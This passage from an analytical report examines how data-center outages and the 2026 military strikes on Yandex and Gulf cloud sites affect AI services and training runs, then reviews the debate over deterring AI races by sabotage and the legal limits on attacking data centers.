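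The same problem was more visible at Hinsdale, where the exchange's backup power and spare circuits were in or passed through one building. ResiliNetsWiki's *Hinsdale Central Office Fire* calls Hinsdale the "canonical example" of redundancy that failed because it was not spread geographically. Wiggins reports that engineers could bypass only 25% of Hinsdale's circuits, compared with 50% at typical exchanges of the same kind in Chicago itself.

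#### What changes when someone is attacking

An attacker can be the common cause of failures at several sites. Unlike an accidental fire, an army that has decided to stop a service can go after each of the sites that support it. A company that calculated its risk from past accidents has left this out, and the 1% may be far too low as well.

Attackers also don't wait for repairs. A company might have six sites, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident in any year. If one burns down and takes six months to rebuild, the chance that an accident disables any of the other five in the meantime is about 2.5%. The company can reasonably accept that risk. Ukraine, by contrast, hit a second Yandex site the day after the first, and a third two days later.

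The Gulf strikes exposed a weakness in keeping availability zones close together. Their separate power and network connections protect customers against a fire, a flood or a failed substation, but Amazon keeps a region's zones within 100 kilometers of each other so that they can copy data between them almost instantly. A signal takes about one millisecond to travel through 100 kilometers of fiber and back, compared with about 50 for 5,000 kilometers. A bank's database can slow down badly if it has to wait 50 milliseconds for a distant copy to confirm every change.

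The zones are close together for a good reason, but this also exposes them to the same war. In March 2026, two of the three UAE zones failed within about a day. The third was also affected, and Amazon was still working on it in September. Damage to equipment shared by the whole region may be part of the reason, though Amazon hasn't said so.

### How much spare capacity is enough?

A surviving site is useful only if it can take on the extra work. Suppose a company spreads its work evenly among six equal sites. If it loses one, the other five can maintain full service only if the sites normally run at no more than five-sixths of their capacity, or 83%. The limit is 67% if the company needs to maintain full service after losing two sites, and 50% after losing three.

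| Sites the company can lose | Highest safe load | Servers needed for every 100 in use | Share of demand met if three sites fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 120 | 60% |
| Two | 67% | 150 | 75% |
| Three | 50% | 200 | 100% |

The third column shows why companies rarely prepare for more than one loss. To be ready to lose three of six sites, a company has to buy twice as many servers as the service normally uses. A company that has prepared for one loss and suffers three can in theory still meet 60% of demand, but it might do worse because overloaded systems sometimes fail completely instead of slowing down.

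Even automatic failover can waste capacity. During the October 2025 outage, Amazon's monitoring marked some healthy machines as failed and took them out of service. Customers whose remaining machines couldn't handle the load saw more errors until engineers switched off the automatic failover.

#### Yandex lost more than it had practiced for

Yandex had prepared for the scenario in the first row of the table. In regular drills, it shut down one of its six data centers and moved the work to the others, according to a BBC News Russian report cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. If the drills went well, the company must have been running at no more than about five-sixths (83%) of capacity during them.

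The strike on Sasovo was close to what Yandex had practiced. The site shut down completely, but this disrupted only some of Yandex's and its customers' services, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. Still, the drills hadn't prepared the company perfectly, since a service with its only working copy in Sasovo would fail no matter how many servers were free elsewhere.

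After the third strike, Yandex had lost two sites and part of another. The six sites didn't have equal capacity, but if they had, Yandex could have kept everything going only if it had been using no more than 50% to 67% of the total, depending on how much of the third site it lost. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026) noted that Yandex had called Kaluga its most powerful data center in Russia. If Kaluga held 30% of total capacity, for example, Yandex would have had to stay below 70% to survive losing that site alone.

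Yandex hasn't published its normal load, but its response to the third strike suggests it had no reserve left. It put its cloud into emergency mode and advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, said this meant that Yandex had "run out of spare capacity."

Meduza argues that Yandex hadn't anticipated drone attacks when it designed its data centers, and cites an October 11 change to its user agreement that disclaimed liability for such attacks. The agreement is weak evidence of how engineers designed the data centers. Yandex's drills are better evidence, because they prepared the company for one loss at a time.

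The same calculation requires even more spare capacity in the UAE. With three equal zones, a customer can lose one without cutting service if it normally uses no more than 67% of its capacity. To survive losing two, it can use no more than 33%, so it has to pay for three times as many servers as it needs. Few customers would have thought that sensible before March 2026, and a copy in another country would probably have protected them better for the money.

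### Which service is harder to stop?

An online service that runs in several distant regions, with enough spare capacity to lose one, is harder to stop than any landline. During the October 2025 outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although the latest changes took longer to reach them. A telephone company could not have offered Hinsdale's residents a similar backup for their landlines, because each line was wired to a single exchange.

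A service that uses several zones in one region should cope well with ordinary accidents, but it is much less protected against war or a fault in software that the zones share. A service in a single building is generally worse off than a telephone exchange, because it may take longer to restore and may permanently lose some of its data. The Korean government had three centers, but for many of its systems the other two provided no effective backup.

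Telephone networks do have one advantage over data centers, because losing an ordinary exchange mostly causes local damage. This was already becoming less true in the 1980s. The Christian Science Monitor's *Callers in Chicago suburbs start to get dial tones again* reported that a typical exchange had grown from 20,000–30,000 lines to 60,000–85,000 in ten years. Even so, the bombing of Iraq in 1991 damaged fewer than half of the country's lines. By contrast, the loss of a few Yandex buildings left people in Central Asia unable to order a taxi.

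## What does losing a data center do to AI models and services?

A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters, that stays the same until the developer updates it. This makes it easier to protect than data that changes every second, such as the locations of a taxi app's drivers. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A link carrying 100 gigabits per second could copy it to another site in less than three minutes.

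A developer that runs a chatbot from several sites has a copy of the model at each one, so destroying one site wouldn't destroy the model, but it would leave fewer chips to run it on. The chatbot may also need data that is harder to move, such as account records and saved conversations.

### Can a chatbot move to another site?

On December 26, 2024, the power failed at a cloud provider's data center used by OpenAI. More than 90% of requests failed in ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and many of OpenAI's APIs, the interfaces that let other companies' software use its models. But OpenAI reported that its text completions API kept working, so some of its models were evidently still running.

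The databases were harder to move. OpenAI had copies of them around the world, but the cloud provider had to step in manually to switch a whole region over to those copies, and the amount of data slowed this down. ChatGPT took seven hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

An OpenAI outage in June 2025 is closer to what would happen if a company lost chips. A routine software update disconnected many of OpenAI's GPU servers from the network, which left too few to answer everyone. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed, according to OpenAI. Most users could still get an answer, at least if they tried again. OpenAI fixed the servers by reinstalling their software, which wouldn't work if an attack had physically destroyed them.

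OpenAI has also had a common-cause failure. On December 11, 2024, all of its services failed or slowed down for more than four hours, even though it ran hundreds of server clusters around the world. It had installed a new monitoring program on all of them. *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (Willison, 2024) quotes the company's explanation that the program made thousands of servers send demanding requests at once, which overwhelmed the software managing most of the large clusters.

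OpenAI had at least three more outages in November 2026:

- On November 9, errors affected 14 parts of its API, including the one for software agents, according to OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026).
- On November 11, people had trouble logging in, signing up and using ChatGPT's work mode, as OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting logins, sign-ups, and ChatGPT features* (2026) reported at the time.
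- On November 25, some users had problems with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex for four hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026).

Nothing in OpenAI's updates pointed to an attack or a damaged building. Leading chatbots fail fairly often for ordinary reasons, and they usually come back the same day because the chips are intact.

### Where would the spare chips come from?

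A developer that rents chips at many sites may still lack a reserve, because one site may hold a large share of its computing power, as Amazon's Indiana campus did for Anthropic. Developers publish little about how they divide users among sites or how many chips they keep free for emergencies.

AI developers have one large reserve, the chips they use for research. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, half of them serving users and half training or testing new models. If it loses a site with 40,000 chips, the remaining 60,000 can still serve every user, but only 10,000 are left for research. Moving chips from research might get the chatbot back to normal within hours or days, but it could delay the next model by months.

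In practice, the developer couldn't use all of this reserve. A model set up for Nvidia's chips needs different software to run on Amazon's or Google's, and some customers' data can't legally leave the country. Even without these obstacles, the developer might have to limit how much people use the chatbot, or switch them to a smaller model that needs fewer chips.

### What does a training run lose?

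Training is harder to move than inference because the chips have to work together. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, and one chip could not get through the training data in a lifetime, so developers divide both among thousands. At each step the chips process different pieces of data and calculate how the parameters should change. They combine their results over the internal network so every copy of the model changes in the same way. The next step can't start until all the chips have finished, so one broken chip can hold up the others.

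If each chip fails about once every five years, a training run on 15,000 chips will be interrupted roughly every three hours. Developers therefore save a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state, at regular intervals. After a failure, they replace the broken part, load the last checkpoint and repeat only the work done since it was saved.

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. If a save takes *s* minutes, failures come every *M* minutes on average and the company saves every *T* minutes, it loses a share of its time equal to about *s*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*). The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the standard estimate of the best interval:

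*T* = √(2 × *s* × *M*)

If a save takes two minutes and failures come every three hours (180 minutes), the best interval between saves is √(2 × 2 × 180), or about 27 minutes. The company then loses about 15% of its time, plus the time it takes to restart. If a save takes only ten seconds, the best interval drops to about eight minutes and the loss to roughly 4%.

#### When the whole site is gone

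This calculation holds only if the checkpoint survives the failure. If the only checkpoints are in the building that burns down, the developer loses the entire run, perhaps months of work. The developer therefore needs a copy somewhere else, which is cheap to make.

A checkpoint is larger than the finished model because it also stores extra numbers that training needs. A common method uses 14 bytes for each parameter: two for the parameter, four for a more precise copy of it, and eight for two running averages that help calculate the next update. For a model with a trillion parameters, the checkpoint is 14 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive. Sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes about 19 minutes.

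Since 19 minutes is less than 27, the company could send every checkpoint to another city before the next one was ready. If a missile destroyed the site at the worst moment, the run would lose about 46 minutes of work. With a link one-tenth as fast, the company could send only some of the checkpoints, and the worst-case loss would be several hours of a run that takes months. The company would also need copies of its training data and code, which it can make in advance.

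Good checkpoints save the work already done, but the company still needs chips to finish the run, and replacing those is far harder. A run with 60 days left on 100,000 chips would need about 240 days on 25,000, assuming the smaller site worked just as efficiently. To avoid that delay, the company would have to take chips from its other projects, rent them in a market that was already tight in 2026, or buy new ones and find a building with enough power and cooling.

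### What happened to Yandex's AI?

The three strikes on Yandex in October 2026 are the best available test because they hit both a popular AI assistant and the machines Yandex uses for training. The assistant, Alisa (Alice in English), answers questions in a chat window and through Yandex's smart speakers.

On October 9, the day of the second strike, Yandex said that some functions of its assistant, Alisa, were unavailable and that answers might be late. It also warned that its speakers might pause before replying and that some smart-home devices might be unreliable, according to Коммерсантъ's *В работе «Алисы» произошел сбой после атак на дата-центры «Яндекса»* (2026). Alisa and the smart-home services had more trouble on October 11, after the third strike. By October 12, Yandex had reported that it was gradually restoring Alisa, search, maps, taxis and email, according to The Insider's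 *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

The assistant never disappeared for long, but it may have got worse. One user quoted in Meduza's *Alice is still chugging along* (2026) wrote that Alisa was still working but "showing clear signs of a personality breakdown". In November people were still complaining that it froze, gave irrelevant answers and stressed words wrongly, and some blamed the strikes.

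They may be right, since a company short of chips might well switch to a smaller model, with much the same result. But InternetUA's *Росіяни скаржаться, що «Аліса» стала «тупішою» після українських ударів по дата-центрах «Яндекса»* (2026) reports that complaints on the outage tracker DownDetector began rising only in late October, about two weeks after the last strike on Yandex, and then grew fivefold in two weeks. An unrelated update could explain that just as well, and news stories about a "dumber" Alisa may have encouraged more people to complain.

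The strikes could not have erased all of Yandex's AI work. On September 21, less than three weeks before the first strike, the company released its new base model, Alice AI Foundation LLM, for anyone to download, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в опенсорс свою новую ИИ-модель, обученную с нуля* (2026). A base model needs more training before it becomes an assistant, but drone strikes in Sasovo could not destroy the copies that others had already downloaded.

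#### The three supercomputers

Yandex uses three supercomputers to train its models, and all three were at the sites that shut down completely. The chip counts and power figures come from Yandex's *Supercomputers* and ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021), and the rankings from ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026).

| Supercomputer | Site before the strikes | Nvidia A100 chips | Power (kilowatts) | World rank, June 2026 |
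|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Sasovo | 1,592 | 583 | 101 |
| Galushkin | Vladimir | Not given | Not given | 134 |
| Lyapunov | Sasovo | 1,096 | 323 | 161 |

A week after the first strike, four computing specialists told the science news outlet T-invariant that they were convinced the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. They were mainly worried about smoke, because soot could have settled on circuit boards that the flames hadn't reached, and it can cause short circuits and corrosion. Cleaning could take months and replacing ruined chips could take years, according to Meduza's republished version, *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026).

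This was a reasonable guess, but it was not based on an inspection of the machines. Some outlets repeated it as fact. InternetUA's *Українські удари відкинули розвиток ШІ у росії на роки* (2026), for example, reported the same day that soot had got into the racks and caused widespread short circuits.

Yandex did not comment until October 26, when it said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to new locations. They were not yet running again, but Yandex said it would keep using them for its services and for training language models, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Российская газета's *"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026) reported that Yandex also planned to spread them over different sites. Separating them shouldn't slow training much, because each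 is an independent cluster.

Yandex's account is more likely than the specialists', though I would not treat the matter as settled until somebody outside the company has seen the supercomputers working. Yandex has seen the machines, which the specialists had not done. It also has an obvious reason to reassure investors, and it waited 18 days after the first strike to say anything. But two weeks later it admitted that it had permanently lost some of its customers' data, so it doesn't hide all bad news. A false claim would also be hard to keep up if the supercomputers never came back.

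The move itself is believable because these machines are small. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov together have 336 servers and draw less than a megawatt, so a few trucks could probably carry them. Nobody could move Colossus 2 that way, whose computing equipment draws more than a thousand times as much power.

Even if nothing was damaged, Yandex couldn't use Chervonenkis and Lyapunov for at least 18 days, or Galushkin for at least 15. The specialists were right that the strikes had put all three out of service, but they probably misjudged how hard it would be to bring them back.

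#### Did the strikes set Russia back by years?

T-invariant went further and warned that Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November. It seems to have meant in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November. That ranking is a poor measure of a country's AI, because owners choose whether to submit their machines and a supercomputer's rank doesn't show how good the models trained on it are.

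The prediction of a setback lasting years assumed that the chips were ruined and that Russia couldn't replace them. If Yandex's statement is true, most of this argument no longer holds, and the losses are several weeks or months of training time and other equipment at the three sites. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) cites experts who expected repairs to take "months or years", but they meant the infrastructure in general, not the supercomputers.

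Russia also seems to have had little AI computing power to lose. The three supercomputers probably have just under 4,000 A100s, assuming Galushkin has about as many chips for its speed as the other two. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so this is equivalent to perhaps 1,200 H100s, less than a thousandth of Colossus 2. Yandex may have other AI chips that it doesn't advertise. The three machines date from 2020 and 2021, and Chervonenkis had already fallen from 19th in the world in 2021 to 101st by June 2026, before any drone attack on it. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) attributes the fall to sanctions, which made it difficult to update the equipment.

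Russia's own AI companies said much the same. In late September, before the strikes, Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, and Yandex's director of AI development, Alexander Krainov, acknowledged that Russian AI was behind that of China and the United States, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026). The gap therefore existed before the drone strikes, though they may have widened it a little.

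Replacing any damaged chips will be slow but probably not impossible. Before the 2022 sanctions, Yandex and Sberbank bought Nvidia's chips and everything else they needed off the shelf, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025). Since then, buyers in Russia have had to find other routes. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet citing The Insider, reports that Moscow State University's $37.4 million supercomputer was built with smuggled Nvidia chips. This suggests that chips still get through, at least in small numbers.

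Market participants cited by The Insider thought it would be nearly impossible to buy a large volume of servers of any kind in Russia before the end of 2026, and they expected prices to rise as cloud companies competed for them. An American developer that lost a large site would not face sanctions, but it would need hundreds of times as many chips.

### Who gets hurt when AI fails?

The documented harm so far is mostly inconvenience. Owners of Yandex's speakers had to wait for answers, and some may have had trouble with lights and other devices controlled through Alisa. People who use a chatbot for questions or homework can usually switch to a competitor's.

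Software agents are more exposed to outages because they call a model repeatedly during long tasks. Two of the OpenAI outages in November affected products for agents, and the one on November 25 disrupted both Codex and ChatGPT Work. A company whose agents rely on one developer's API can't always switch to another in the middle of a task. OpenAI has not said how many tasks these outages interrupted, or whether any of the interruptions did lasting damage.

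The documented cases affecting hospitals and patients, such as the Nashville bombing and the trouble with glucose monitoring after the Yandex strikes, involve networks and ordinary cloud services. There is no sign that an AI model failed in either case, and no documented strike has harmed a patient by stopping a medical AI system.

There is even less evidence about military users. Nobody has shown that the Gulf strikes interrupted the US military's use of Claude, but the military would have good reason to keep a wartime interruption secret.

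## Who has reason to attack AI data centers, and what restrains them?

Armies already at war carried out all the data center strikes of 2026. Criminals, lone extremists and governments at peace may also want to attack data centers, but their motives and restraints are different.

### Armies, criminals and lone attackers

An army's most obvious motive for attacking a data center is that its enemy may be using it. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic's Claude was part of a system that helped US forces select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. Iran and Russia gave military use as their reason for striking data centers, while Ukraine said it was retaliating.

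Murphy, in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers and what that does*, suggests that the data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) may simply have been targets of opportunity, since they are large, fairly fragile and have no air defenses of their own. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the country, and some of those that got through hit airports and hotels. If Murphy is right, Iran's real reason for hitting the data centers had little to do with their role in AI. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* adds that Iran may have wanted to achieve several effects at once, or just to show what it could do.

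Criminals usually want money, so they need a victim who can still pay. A ransomware gang, which scrambles a victim's files and sells the key, gains nothing from burning down the servers. In June 2024, one such gang locked a national data center in Indonesia, disrupting more than 200 government agencies, and demanded $8 million. The government refused, and the gang later released the key for free. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Scott Algeier, who runs a group that shares threat warnings among technology companies, compared data centers to banks because both hold valuables. For an AI developer, these include its finished models.

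The best-documented plot by an individual had nothing to do with AI. In April 2021, after someone reported his posts on a militia forum, the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan, when he accepted what he thought were explosives from an undercover FBI employee. Prosecutors said he planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia because he believed it served the FBI and the CIA, and that he hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet." He greatly overestimated the effect, since most of the internet kept working during Amazon's Northern Virginia outage in October 2025. He was sentenced to ten years in prison.

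In 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local data center. Bloomberg Government describes the shooting as a sign of the tension around the AI building boom. If the attacker opposed the project and acted for that reason, they targeted a person who could influence a planning decision rather than a guarded building. Security professionals say the FBI has increased its contact with data center owners, but two cases five years apart, with different grievances, are weak evidence of a violent movement against AI.

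No government has openly attacked a data center out of fear of a rival's AI, but some government advisers have discussed it. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama White House, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. The report recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. The options Stokes raises include preventive strikes on Chinese data centers.

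Wilkins (2026) is headlined *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, but Stokes, the official in question, called military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, said that striking data centers because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness."

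### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

A more systematic version of this idea appeared in March 2025, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed that the threat of sabotage could stop countries from racing to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither side could start a nuclear war and survive it. The argument has five steps:

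1. A country that alone had superintelligence could overpower every other country, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rival governments understand this and would rather take risks than wait.
3. They can tell when a country is making such a bid.
4. They can disrupt the bid, at first with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, with physical attacks on data centers.
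5. Because governments expect this, they don't make the bid.

The argument for MAIM is both a forecast and advice. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version for general readers, predicts that MAIM will become "the default regime" and urges the United States to make its position clear to rivals. A threat can be worth making even if it wouldn't arise on its own, so an objection to the forecast doesn't always defeat the advice.

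Critics have questioned whether a lead in AI would let one country dominate the others. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal a leading American model anyway. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, which would leave no single moment when one country could dominate. Stokes's report also says that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which makes preventive strikes harder to justify.

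Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a small lead, such as six months, could suddenly become a large one through "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. Governments may fear this without being sure it will happen, and their beliefs about superintelligence may affect their decisions more than whether those beliefs are correct.

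#### Can rivals see the bid in time?

Anyone with satellite images can watch a large data center being built, as Epoch AI does, but it is much harder to tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions.

Jason Ross Arnold adds in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that progress depends on better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with R1, a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and the other side might treat the spying as part of the race, since it could help the spies steal the technology.

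Arnold worries about false alarms as well as missed warnings, and a calculation shows why false alarms may be common. Suppose that a rival makes a real bid in 5% of years, and that spies notice 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Over 1,000 years, the spies would notice 45 of the 50 real bids and raise 95 false alarms, so only about a third of their 140 alarms would be correct. These percentages are invented, but whenever real bids are rare, even good spies will produce many false alarms.

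Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no one has used a cyberattack to bring down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it would be even better to inspect data centers and hold talks in which each side explains what it would not tolerate.

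I find the point about ambiguity only partly convincing. A blackout is obvious once it happens, but a recursion would probably develop gradually from the AI-assisted research companies already do. Inspections would help more. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. But neither government has publicly said what AI project it would sabotage.

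#### Would sabotage delay the bid enough?

Destroying a training run would cause little loss of work if the developer kept checkpoints in another city. Destroying its chips would do more harm. In the earlier example, a developer that lost three-quarters of its chips finished its run 180 days late, a delay about as long as the lead that Wildeford and Delaney gave the United States. A rival would therefore have to do that much damage to catch up, and even that would fail if the developer could rent other chips.

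The threat of sabotage might not deter a country from pursuing an AI project, even if the resulting delay would be long enough to matter. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr noted that a country that gives up its project loses it just as a country that suffers sabotage does. If it carries on, it at least has a chance of succeeding.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a country determined to race, because that country would have to spend money protecting its sites and might avoid the most dangerous kinds of research if those were the most likely to provoke sabotage. The reply is reasonable, but it defends a weaker claim than the one in step five. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is otherwise fairly sympathetic to deterrence, also concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI development, not stop it permanently.

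#### Would it escalate?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a missile strike by either on the other's data centers could start a catastrophic war. Even a cyberattack might be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China's leaders fear nuclear escalation, they may prefer to risk American dominance rather than attack, and the United States may treat their threats to attack as a bluff.

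*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear version of this choice. A country considering a first strike gains *V* if it disarms its enemy, which happens with probability *π*. If the strike fails, it suffers damage *D* from retaliation, and it pays a cost *I* either way. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

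Suppose that *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. If the strike has a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must be worth only about 12. If the chance is 10%, the prize must be worth 910, about nine times the damage from retaliation. Missiles that can survive a first strike make nuclear war less attractive because they lower the chance of disarming the enemy. The paper argues that a race to AGI has no such safeguard, because the loser would be too weak to retaliate.

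Hendrycks and Khoja can answer this because MAIM relies on sabotage before anyone wins, not on retaliation afterward. But the formula also applies to the saboteur. For the saboteur, *π* is the chance of stopping the rival's project without serious retaliation, and *D* is enormous as long as the rival still has its nuclear weapons. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the saboteur thinks losing the race would be nearly as bad as a nuclear war, or that its attack will stay small or secret.

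Mazarr fears that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance" in which each side watches the other so anxiously that it misreads something harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create the dangers critics blame on MAIM. They propose agreed steps of escalation, beginning with minor sabotage, to give both sides a chance to stop before anyone fires a missile. They are right that dropping the idea would not remove the fear behind it, but announcing a policy of sabotage could still make that fear worse. Mazarr suggests that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects at all.

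#### Do dispersed or buried sites defeat it?

Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined country could put its AI data centers underground or spread the work among many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the centers' size and heat would make them difficult to bury.

Spreading the work across sites is easier, and developers already do it to some extent. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. But a single training run can be spread only so far, because distance slows the exchange of results between its chips.

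The two camps also disagree about whether data centers should be easy to attack. The MAIM proposal recommends that countries avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends making the AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. Mazarr agrees, and argues that nuclear deterrence worked because each side's weapons could survive an attack.

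Partly protecting an AI project might be worse than protecting it fully or not at all. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. Companies have good commercial reasons to stop hackers, whatever the effect on the strategic balance, so attackers may lose their milder options first.

#### What do the 2026 strikes add?

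In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney wrote that the world saw missile attacks on data centers as "beyond the pale." Within 18 months, Iran, Russia and Ukraine had all attacked data centers with drones or missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja had predicted that norms would change as governments came to see advanced AI as a danger. The norm weakened for a different reason. The attackers were already at war, and none said it was trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

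The strikes also showed that physical attacks can disable computing equipment for weeks or months. However, the targets in the Gulf were regional cloud sites, and Yandex's supercomputers were tiny compared with the largest American sites. The losses are therefore weak evidence of how long an attack would delay a leading developer with many more chips.

When Ukraine struck Russia, a nuclear power, the two had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, so the strikes added little to it. A first missile between two countries at peace would be a much bigger step, so Ukraine's experience doesn't show that attacking a nuclear power's data centers is safe. Nor can a list of attacks show whether MAIM has discouraged anyone, since it leaves out any attacks that were deterred.

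### When does the law allow an attack on a data center?

The law of armed conflict governs how armies fight, whichever side started the war. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on civilian objects, which it defines as everything that is not a military objective. A building is a military objective only if it passes both parts of a test:

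- Its nature, location, purpose or use must "make an effective contribution to military action."
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but the same basic rules bind them as customary law, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

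For a data center, the first part usually depends on what an army is doing there now or plans to do. Storing intelligence or running targeting software would count, but storing personnel records for park rangers would not. A military contract held by the owner would not be enough by itself. The second part rules out speculative benefits. If a data center trained a military AI model that now runs elsewhere, and the army has no further plans for the site, the past training is not a reason to bomb it.

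An attacker that isn't sure whether a data center is a military target has to treat it as civilian. The law requires an army to find out before it attacks, which is a problem for Iran, because its Fars news agency said the aim of the Bahrain attack was to find out what part such centers played in the enemy's military work. Just Security also doubts that the US military kept sensitive data at the Gulf sites, because US military rules generally require cloud companies to store such data in the United States or on military premises. It is somewhat more plausible that the military ran AI at the sites, since a nearby data center responds faster, but there is no public evidence of that either.

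#### When an army and a hospital share a cloud

Under the law of war, an object is either a military objective or civilian. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) therefore calls the concept of a "dual-use object", often applied to buildings with both military and civilian users, misleading. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant view, military use of part of a data center can make the whole building a military objective. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue that decades of attacks on shared buildings have blurred the line that protects civilians, and that the United States played a critical role in this.

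Even then, the attack must be proportionate. The expected harm to civilians and civilian property must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose that an army runs targeting software on some of a data center's servers, while a hospital keeps patient records on others. Just Security describes two views of what the attacker has to count:

| Expected harm | View of the United States and Israel | View of the International Committee of the Red Cross |
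|---|---|---|
| The hospital's servers in the same building | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Patients who die because doctors can't see the records | Counts, if foreseeable | Counts, if foreseeable |
| Bank customers who can't log in for a day | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Under the Red Cross view, the attacker also has to consider a narrower attack, such as a cyber operation that cuts off only the army's access. Lawyers still disagree about whether losing civilian data counts as damage if the servers survive, and whether a system counts as damaged if it only stops working.

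Harm to patients counts under both views, but an attacker may not know that patients depend on the data center. Data centers rarely reveal whose services they host, partly for security reasons, and an attacker is legally required to consider only the harm it could have foreseen. A hospital could therefore lose some of its legal protection because nobody outside the company knew where its records were.

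Backups complicate the comparison further. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says that spare copies elsewhere don't affect whether destroying a site offers a military advantage. Just Security agrees that the advantage can still be definite, but considers it smaller if the army can use another copy, so less civilian harm would be acceptable. An army that backs up its data well may therefore give civilians who share its cloud slightly more legal protection.

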